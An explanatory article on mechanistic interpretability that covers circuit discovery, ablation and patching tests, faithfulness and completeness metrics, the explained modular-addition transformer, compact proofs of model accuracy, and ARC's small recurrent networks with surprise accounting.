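# When a Full Circuit Explanation of a Model Behaviour Is Out of Reach, and What Researchers Settle For

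## What a full explanation would contain, and how one is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the internal parts that do it. Engineers don't write the program inside a network. They design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and researchers then have to find out what method the network learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares this to reverse engineering an engine or software. Researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the proposals.

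A full explanation of a behaviour would state what every contributing part of the model computes and how the parts combine, leaving no sizeable share of the behaviour unexplained. Very few behaviours have such an explanation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) observe in their overview, *Unboxing the Black Box*, that most research addresses only fragments of this goal. The value of a partial explanation depends on what researchers claim for it and how they tested it.

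### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After L layers it equals

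h = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where h₀ is the starting vector and aₖ and mₖ are the contributions of the two halves of layer k. A last step turns the total into one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

The a terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head takes a weighted mixture of what the residual stream holds at earlier tokens, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add together. The m terms come from the feed-forward or MLP layer, which works on one token at a time. Each of its hidden units, called MLP neurons, computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result.

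Each part of the model adds its output to the same sum, so a head in layer 10 can directly use the output of a neuron in layer 2. Researchers therefore draw a transformer as a graph with an edge from each part to every later part. Here, a component is whatever an explanation treats as one unit, and a circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour.

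### Three claims about a behaviour

Researchers have to define a behaviour before they can explain it, which in practice means choosing a task, a set of inputs and a score. In an invented example, the task is verb agreement and the inputs are a few hundred openings like "The keys on the table". The score is the logit of the right verb ("are") minus the logit of the wrong one ("is"), averaged over the inputs. Logits are on a natural-logarithm scale, so a score of 4.0 means the model rates the right verb about 55 times as probable as the wrong one.

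A full explanation of this behaviour needs three claims: which components matter, what each one computes, and how they combine. For example, one head might find the subject and copy its number, singular or plural, and a later head might read that the subject is plural and make "are" more likely. Finding which components matter is by far the easiest part. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates it with a program that disrupts connections one by one and discards those that barely affect the score. Researchers still have to work out what the remaining components do.

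Locating a circuit does not explain it, though a diagram of the circuit can look like an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simplified causal model whose output stays close to the circuit's, and notes that every circuit therefore counts as an interpretation of itself. This trivial interpretation adds nothing to our understanding of the circuit. Knowing where a computation happens also doesn't determine how to interpret it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that small networks trained on the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, contained many different circuits that each computed the function perfectly, and that each circuit had several valid interpretations.

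### Removing parts and swapping them

To test whether a component matters, researchers use ablation, which means removing the component's contribution and measuring how the model's score changes. They must choose what to put in its place. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. This is crude because later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. If the set mixes singular and plural subjects, the average preserves the information that there was a noun but not whether it was singular or plural. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, perhaps "The key on the table", so that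 later components receive something realistic but wrong.

The choice of ablation can change which circuit a researcher finds. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examine a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so the connection looks dispensable under resampling, which leaves them intact, but essential under zeroing, which removes them. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, and a researcher implicitly decides that by choosing an ablation.

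A larger example comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which covers three language models of three to four billion parameters. The prompts list sentences with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the model has to label one more sentence. To test their circuit in one model, Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao replaced the output of all the other heads at the final position. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the circuit did no better than a random set of heads, or none at all. When they came from closely matched prompts, a slightly enlarged circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right label, far more than a random set did. A percentage like this is therefore hard to interpret unless the ablation method is reported with it.

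Activation patching uses the same machinery for a more pointed question. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies a component's activity from one run into the other, and measures the change:

effect = score on the original run − score with the copied activity

If copying one attention head's output from the run on "The key on the table" into the run on "The keys on the table" makes the model more likely to predict "is", that head's output contains information about whether the subject is singular or plural, or at least about something correlated with it.

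Patching can also test a claim about what a component computes. Causal scrubbing, a method described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), swaps in activity from inputs that the claim treats as equivalent. If the claim is true, the behaviour should survive. Gao and Gao ran a similar check on their claim that the model stores each sentence's class at the label that follows it. Copying the relevant activity from a prompt where one sentence had changed class moved the answer by 2.35 nats (natural-log units, the same scale as a logit difference). When the sentence had changed but its class had not, copying the activity moved the answer by at most 0.06 nats. This is good evidence that the class, rather than the sentence's other content, reaches the answer.

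Claims about how components combine need tests on the connections between them, and these tests are rarer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies keep a chosen component with all its outgoing connections, including ones the researchers never identified, which can make the circuit look better than it is. Gao and Gao's diagram showed one set of heads passing information to a later set, but when they cut connections, they found that only a quarter to a third of the effect went through the later set. The rest went through the late MLP layers or straight to the output.

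### Faithfulness, and what it can miss

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit, run with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Write F(M) for the score of the model and F(C) for the score of the circuit alone. Then

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M) × 100%

In the verb example, the model scores 4.0 logits. If the circuit alone scores 3.4, its faithfulness is 3.4 / 4.0 = 85%, and it leaves 0.6 logits unexplained.

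Even this simple ratio depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose there are only two inputs. The model scores 7.0 on the first and 1.0 on the second, while the circuit scores 5.6 and 1.2. The average scores are 4.0 and 3.4, giving 85% as before. But the percentages for the two inputs are 80% and 120%, which average to 100%. Miller and colleagues found that the order made a substantial difference for the GPT-2 name circuit. They also found that results varied widely between individual prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average while overshooting on some inputs and failing on others.

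Redundancy is the more serious problem. Suppose two groups of heads, A and B, each detect a plural subject, and either group is enough to produce the right verb. A circuit containing only A scores 3.4, or 85%, even though it omits half of the mechanism. Researchers can reveal this by removing A from both the circuit and the model. The circuit is then empty and scores 0, while the model still has B and might score 3.2.

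That comparison is the basis of completeness, the property that a circuit leaves out no component that matters. In the definition of Wang and colleagues, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every subset K of the circuit's components. Circuit and model must agree when intact and go on agreeing as both suffer the same damage. Nobody can run this test in full on a circuit of any size. Twenty-six heads, the number in their name circuit, have about 67 million subsets. So researchers sample, and the result depends on how hard they look: random subsets made that circuit seem complete, and a deliberate search then found subsets that opened a gap almost as large as the behaviour itself.

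Asking for the smallest faithful circuit does not identify a single explanation when two faithful circuits are equally small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which two internal nodes each copy the input and an output fires if either node does. Either node alone forms a perfectly faithful circuit that cannot be made smaller, so the faithfulness score does not favour one over the other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls the existence of faithful circuits that hardly overlap "strong circuit non-uniqueness".

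Researchers don't yet know how common such backups are. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models for backups to the circuits that distinguish animate from inanimate things. After a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 was deleted, a new search of the remaining connections never found one with a faithfulness above 0.0005. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit in those models, but weaker evidence against backups in general, because the second search used the same method as the first and would miss whatever that method can't detect.

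Minimality is the converse requirement, that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. The obvious test, removing components one at a time, can both miss necessary components and flag unnecessary ones. When A and B are both in the circuit, removing a head from A changes nothing because B compensates, even though the head contributes to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore count a component as necessary if removing it matters once some other set, here B, has been removed. The test also fails when two components cancel out. Removing either one changes the score, so each looks necessary, but the circuit could do without the pair because removing both leaves the score unchanged. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) accordingly distinguishes four grades of minimality. The weakest requires only that the circuit contain some component whose removal breaks it, and the strongest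 requires that no smaller faithful circuit exist.

Real models can make each of these criteria hard to meet. In the labelling circuit of Gao and Gao, no single head contributed more than 0.14 nats to a 1.3-nat answer. About two dozen heads push against the most recent label, and removing them together nearly triples that label's margin. When the researchers enlarged the circuit to 189 heads, it scored higher than the intact model because many of the excluded heads pushed against the answer. They eventually gave up on finding a role for every head and instead described groups of heads by what each group reads and writes.

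### Choosing better units

All these tests take the components as given, but a head or neuron may be a poor unit to explain. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activity that stands for one recognisable concept. Three features can share two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. The features then interfere somewhat with one another, which does little harm if they are rarely active together, but each neuron takes part in more than one feature. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still unproven in large language models and that polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Some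 researchers also dispute that neurons are so hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo the overlap. It is trained to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. A transcoder is similar, but it uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers can then build a circuit out of features, which are often easier to name than neurons. However, both methods approximate the original model imperfectly, so the circuit may miss some of what the model does. The dictionary can also contain millions of features.

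### Why the cost grows

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. According to *Step 01* of Modular's guide to building the model, it has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. A patient team could examine every head, but not every neuron with the same care, and there are far more connections than components. There are 9,504 pairs of heads in which one sits in an earlier layer than the other, and about 623 million such pairs of neurons. The number of paths grows even faster. A path from input to output that passes through at most one head in each layer has 13 options per layer (one of the 12 heads or none), which gives about 23 trillion paths, not counting those through neurons. This exponential growth is why Miller and colleagues describe tests on whole paths as often intractable.

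Varied inputs make a behaviour harder to explain fully, because different parts of the model can take over on different inputs. The heads that handle "The keys on the table" may not be enough for "The keys that the man lost", where a second subject and its verb come between "keys" and the main verb. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of transfer on GPT-2's name task. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. The first score was already poor, so the search method may be partly responsible. Still, an explanation can fail on any new sentence form, so researchers have to check each one.

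According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it targets. Most of the methods behind such figures explain the choice of only one token. A paragraph-long answer contains a hundred or more such choices, each of which becomes part of the input to the next.

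## Modular addition: a small transformer explained almost completely

The field's best-known success is an explanation of a transformer that only adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the model and then worked out its method from its weights and activity. Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, on which five hours after nine is two. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 = 37.

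The model receives three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and predicts the answer at the equals sign. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Since a and b each run from 0 to 112, there are only 12,769 questions, and researchers can check a claim about the model on all of them. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the questions. It soon memorised those, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

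### Adding by rotation

The tokens start out as arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. During training, the model learns to place the numbers around a circle, so that adding b amounts to turning by b steps.

Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The embedding, which is the table that supplies each token's starting vector, represents a by two numbers, cos(wa) and sin(wa). These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The embedding does the same for b. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates using two identities from school trigonometry:

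cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The result is the point for a + b. Sums above 112 need no special treatment because 113 steps make a whole number of turns. Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the weights can store them and the score is a weighted sum. A cosine peaks at 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer.

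A smaller modulus makes this easy to follow by hand. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, so that one step is about 51.4 degrees. The point for 3 is (−0.901, 0.434) and the point for 5 is (−0.223, −0.975). The identities give

cos(w(3+5)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(3+5)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

This is the point for 1, one step round the circle. The scores for the candidates 0 to 6 are 0.62, 1.00, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90 and −0.22, so the answer is 1.

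With 113 candidates, a single frequency doesn't separate the right answer clearly enough from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and a candidate eight away scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the right answer still scores 1 but that candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two waves removes the near-tie. The model uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the candidate eight away about 1.4.

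### The evidence, and the loose ends

Nanda and colleagues first looked at the weights. They rewrote the embedding as a sum of waves and found that only six frequencies had noticeable strength. The later parts of the model use five of these. The map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the map's size. When the researchers measured the MLP's activity along each direction, the predicted wave in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

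The researchers then used ablations to test whether the model depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply raised the loss (the training error score), while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activity raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. Four more models trained from different random starting points used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

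The explanation also helped show that grokking is more gradual than it looks from the model's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the model would do during training with only the key frequencies, and with those frequencies removed. The rotation algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen questions was still flat. Accuracy jumped later, as the training procedure's pressure towards small weights removed the memorised answers.

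Some parts of the account are much less exact. The five waves explain 95% of the variation in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in one frequency captures more than 85% of the activity, but the other 79 fit less well. Some ablations improve the model, which is good evidence that the leftover activity isn't needed for the right answer, but also means that the explanation describes a cleaner network than the real one.

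The largest gap in the explanation is in the MLP. The trigonometric identities require multiplication, but an MLP neuron can only take a weighted sum and apply a fixed function, which in this model is ReLU. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Attention heads can multiply because they scale what they copy by an attention weight. Two of the four heads do this for one frequency each, which leaves much of the multiplication to the MLP. Nanda and colleagues showed the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. They also noted that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort on a task that a single circuit solves. Language models, which learn addition as one skill among many, use a messier mix of methods.

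### Turning an explanation into a proof

The percentage of variation explained doesn't measure how good an explanation is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter measure, in which researchers use the explanation to prove that the model is accurate, then measure the proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees. Another approach, surprise accounting, measures explanations in bits.

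Each proof consists of a program that takes the model's weights and computes a lower bound on its accuracy, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

One can prove things about a model without understanding anything about it. In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Gross described the two extremes. Without running the model at all, one can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0%. Running it on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. Between these, running it on half the inputs guarantees up to 50%. An explanation is useful if it improves on this, with either a better guarantee for the same computation or the same guarantee for less.

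Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers even simpler than the modular addition model. Each has one attention head and no MLP, receives four numbers between 0 and 63, and has to output the largest. The 151 they trained had an average accuracy of 99.92%. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention, and the head copies whatever it attends to.

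They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. The table gives four of them, with averages over the 151 models.

| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| As above, but with the worst case for all numbers well below the largest | about 2 million | 70.2% |
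| As above, but with attention scores reduced to their main pattern and a cheap bound on the rest | about 2 million | 31.6% |

The second row shows how understanding can replace computation. Because the head outputs a weighted average of what it reads, Gross and colleagues could prove that if the model is right on certain simple sequences built from an input's own numbers, it is right on the input too. These sequences contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. Checking them takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The saving grows with the length of the input. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the same kind of shortcut guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

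The proofs in the lower rows use more of the explanation but give weaker guarantees. For example, the attention pattern is close to, but not exactly, a single rising scale from small numbers to large ones. Proofs that treated it as a single scale gave better guarantees for models in which this was closer to being true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this conflict in general terms. It measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the shortness of the proof. A good explanation allows a tighter bound for a given proof length, or a shorter proof for a given bound. The proof in the last row saves little computation overall because Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for checking the copying step, which still required the most computation.

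A weak guarantee does not always mean a weak explanation, though, because the guarantee also depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Gross and colleagues used a trick for bounding sums of two quantities that vary by different amounts. Without it, the 70.2% in the third row falls to 34.9%, with about the same computation and the same understanding of the model.

### Why small errors make short proofs weak

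A proof has to hold for every input, so its writer must allow for the most damaging values that the unexplained parts of a model could take. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Small errors usually cancel out, but the writer can't count on this without showing why, so pessimal ablation is much harsher than mean ablation. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1.

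A real example is the attention scores in the maximum-finding models, which come from multiplying four matrices. In one model, Gross and colleagues subtracted the main patterns from each matrix, and the remainders looked like random noise. The exact product of the remainders can change one number's score relative to another's by at most 1.85. The main pattern separates neighbouring numbers by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise has little effect.

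But a short proof has to avoid multiplying the matrices out, because that step takes a lot of computation. When the researchers multiplied only some of them, the best bound they could prove was 5.67. When they multiplied none, it was 97, or about 14 steps on the number scale. A cruder method, which multiplies together a standard measure of each matrix's size, gave 2,732. The range from 0 to 63 spans only about 440, so a bound of 2,732 can't rule out that the model attends to the smallest number instead of the largest. Replacing the 5.67 bound with the 97 bound cut the guaranteed accuracy for this model from 64% to 29%.

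These bounds all describe the same model. The noise was always small, but the researchers had no short explanation of why it stays small when the matrices combine. Gross and colleagues speculate that for many networks no such explanation exists. If they are right, this is a serious obstacle to short proofs about large models, where errors pass through many more steps. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of worst cases. In the interview with Filan, Gross described projects that retrain networks to suppress the noise, and said that no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs had turned up so far.

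Researchers have written these proofs by hand, which is also a practical obstacle. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck for larger models and proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers of a model at once.

### How the MLP doubles an angle

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines the part that Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained. It studies a simpler, related model that adds modulo 59 and whose attention heads always give a and b equal weight. Such heads can only average the two points on the circle, not multiply them. The average lies in the direction halfway between the points, at the angle w(a+b)/2, so the MLP has to double the angle. Researchers call this method the "pizza" algorithm, to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm of the original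 model.

Almost every neuron in the model works mainly at one frequency and has its own offset, or phase, φ. The neuron computes ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], and its output weight for the candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). Yip and colleagues noticed that the phase in the output weights is almost exactly double the phase in the input weights, and that the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the neuron's value times the cosine in its output weight and whose width is set by the overall size of its weights. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral, which has an exact value:

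∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the wave that peaks at the correct answer. So no neuron needs to multiply a by b or double an angle; the doubling comes from the sum over all of them.

To test this, Yip and colleagues bounded the gap between the rectangles and the true area. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from it. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the neurons and covers every input at once. The resulting error bounds were between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% is somewhat informative, but a naive bound already gives 85%. The actual error, found by trying every input, was only 3% to 5%. Most of the difference again comes from cancellation, since regions where the rectangles overestimate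 the area are often next to regions where they underestimate it. The researchers didn't know how to account for this with little computation. ReLU splits into a linear part, which is easy to handle separately, and an absolute value, which these figures cover. The bounds apply to the MLP's error, not the model's accuracy.

The pizza formula was also incomplete. It explained only 86% of the variation in the logits, while the clock formula explained 98%. The pizza formula predicts weak scores whenever a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the average of two opposite points is close to the centre. The clock formula does not have this weakness. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fainter second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one, which strengthens the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite.

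The integral account fits many models but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Within those 100, the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. Later theory supports the general picture. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network built in a similar way, with random phases, gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that a trained two-layer network still worked perfectly when the researchers replaced ReLU with any of a broad class of other functions. According to *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026), a neuron trained alone need not settle on a single frequency, so the pattern seems to depend on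 having many neurons.

### Testing an explanation step by step

Testing an explanation on sampled inputs takes much less work than proving it. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) write an explanation as a short program with one step for each stage of the network, and test it on a sample of inputs. They check whether each step's result matches the network's activity at that stage, and whether the network still gives the same answer when that result replaces the activity. They run both tests on single steps and also cumulatively from the first step, because errors can compound here too. For example, if each of 20 steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program fails on every input.

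Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation only one component at a time. Palumbo and colleagues also ran cumulative tests, and the explanation passed without an error. But for the middle step, which computes the waves in a + b, this result depended on treating two states as equal if both led to the same answer. When they instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, the program and the network never matched. The explanation predicts the model's answers much better than its exact internal values.

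Palumbo and colleagues also explained a new model, a two-layer transformer that solves small logic puzzles known as 2-SAT. Each puzzle has ten conditions on five true-or-false variables, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the model predicts whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. It is right 99.76% of the time. The first layer gathers each condition into a single position. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 MLP neurons do nearly all the computation by brute force. Each of these neurons responds when certain of the 32 possible assignments satisfy the puzzle. If any of them is strongly active, the model outputs "satisfiable".

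The account of the first layer matched the model on every test puzzle, if we ignore the order of the two variables within a condition. The neurons were harder to describe. Palumbo and colleagues first tried simple descriptions of the form "active if any of these assignments works", which got at least one of the 34 neurons wrong on up to 31% of puzzles. More complicated descriptions, which also let some assignments suppress a neuron, reduced this to 18%. Yet the simple descriptions were better at preserving the model's answers. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with the predictions, the simple descriptions changed 0.3% of answers and the complicated ones changed 1.3%. Both results required setting every active neuron to a deliberately high value. Without this, the simple descriptions changed about 13% of answers and the complicated ones 25%.

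## A 432-parameter network that resists explanation

A network can be much smaller than the modular addition model and still be harder to explain. That model's map from neurons to answers alone contains 57,856 numbers. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or adjustable numbers. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest network its researchers "more-or-less" fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into fully understanding one with 432, but did not succeed.

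ARC released the networks during a debate about whether researchers should aim for complete understanding. It argued that researchers with that aim have spent too much effort partially understanding enormous models and too little fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

### The task and the network

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 0.9, 1.5, 0.7, 1.2, the answer is the fourth position. Each is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads the numbers one at a time and keeps a short list of values, the hidden state, that it updates after each number. If h is the hidden state and x the latest number, then

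h ← ReLU(W·h + U·x), starting from h = 0

logits = V·h, after the last number

The network's answer is the position with the highest logit. U, W and V are tables of weights, and the network uses the same U and W at every step. With d hidden neurons and n numbers to read, the tables have d, d² and n·d entries. The total is 10 parameters for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers. The inputs are independent random numbers from the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

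### An explanation as an estimate

ARC wants to know why a trained network gets most answers right, and it expects an explanation to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from its weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random sequences and counting the right answers. Sampling assumes that whatever made the network right on those sequences will work on others too, without identifying what it was.

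Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that has 2ⁿ possible inputs. Suppose a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, but a hundred test inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ because nothing found in the network's structure connects those hundred inputs to the rest.

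Mechanistic estimates can be very crude. For example, one could estimate without any analysis that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore judges these estimates in two ways.

One is to compare their error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p, sampling N sequences gives an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. The 432-parameter network has an accuracy of 95.3%, so 10,000 sequences typically give an error of about 0.2 percentage points. An error that small is hard to beat with the same amount of computation, because each run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications and a laptop can do all 10,000 in well under a second.

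ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well. More exactly, for every type of network there is an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of roughly the same length as the weights or shorter, meets two conditions for every tolerance ε:

running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of the network

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

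Sampling with 1/ε² runs achieves the same on average. In this simple form, the principle has a loophole because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC closes it by asking for estimates that are good on average over a family of questions about the same network, with too many questions for a short explanation to list the answers. The principle is still not fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

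The other way is surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correctly guessed coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand coincidence about 10. Suppose a network gets 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. To someone who expected it to guess at random, that is 1,000 bits of surprise. A good explanation reduces the figure, but it can add surprise of its own if it relies on some of the weights happening to have the right values. So

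total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left over once it is known

Training can also be measured in bits. Selecting one setting out of 2⁴⁰ takes 40 bits of optimisation. ARC defines full understanding as a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. If an explanation relies on more coincidences than training could have arranged, some of them must have a reason that the explanation leaves out.

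### Ten parameters and six regions

The 10-parameter network reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to point to the smaller. It makes about one mistake in 13,000.

ReLU is the only complication in the network's arithmetic. Once we know which neurons are on (above zero), what remains is a weighted sum. The plane of possible inputs therefore divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge

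logit of x₁ − logit of x₀ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ from wedge to wedge. The answer is right if this is negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger.

ARC first rescales the neurons so that their input weights are +1 and −1, which changes nothing in the output. If x₀ is positive, the first neuron then holds x₀ after one step and the second holds 0. After the next step they hold

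ReLU(x₁ − r·x₀) and ReLU(s·x₀ − x₁)

where r is at most 1 and s is at least 1. When x₁ is well above x₀, only the first neuron is on, and it raises the logit of x₀. When x₁ is well below x₀, only the second is on, and it raises the logit of x₁. Both wedges give the right answer. Between them, around the line x₀ = x₁, both neurons are on. A negative x₀ gives three more wedges with the same arrangement, so there are six in all.

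All the mistakes occur in the two middle wedges, where the answer is right everywhere only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. ARC found that they are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The line at which the network changes its answer is therefore very slightly tilted away from x₀ = x₁, and inputs that fall between the two lines get the wrong answer. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that these two slivers cover. Each has an angle of about ½ × 2⁻¹¹ radians:

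error rate ≈ 2 × (½ × 2⁻¹¹) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC then counts the surprise in each step of the explanation:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
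| Work out the six wedges | 0 |
| Check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four outer wedges | 4 |
| Check that a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the two middle wedges | 22 |
| Total | about 40 |

Steps that would work for any weights add no surprise, and almost none is left over because the estimate is nearly exact. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation in training, which probably had to make the coefficients in the middle wedges almost equal. But this is a judgement, since nobody measured the optimisation. The size of the weights gives only an upper limit, 320 bits at 32 bits per weight.

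The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand. If every weight is set to +1 or −1, with the signs that training found, the neurons end up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the network compares the two numbers.

### Why checking every region stops working

ARC calls this analysis "brute force" because it checks the regions almost one by one. Each neuron can be on or off after each number, so a network with d neurons that reads n numbers has up to 2^(d·n) on-off patterns. Most of these can't occur, but the number of possible ones still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

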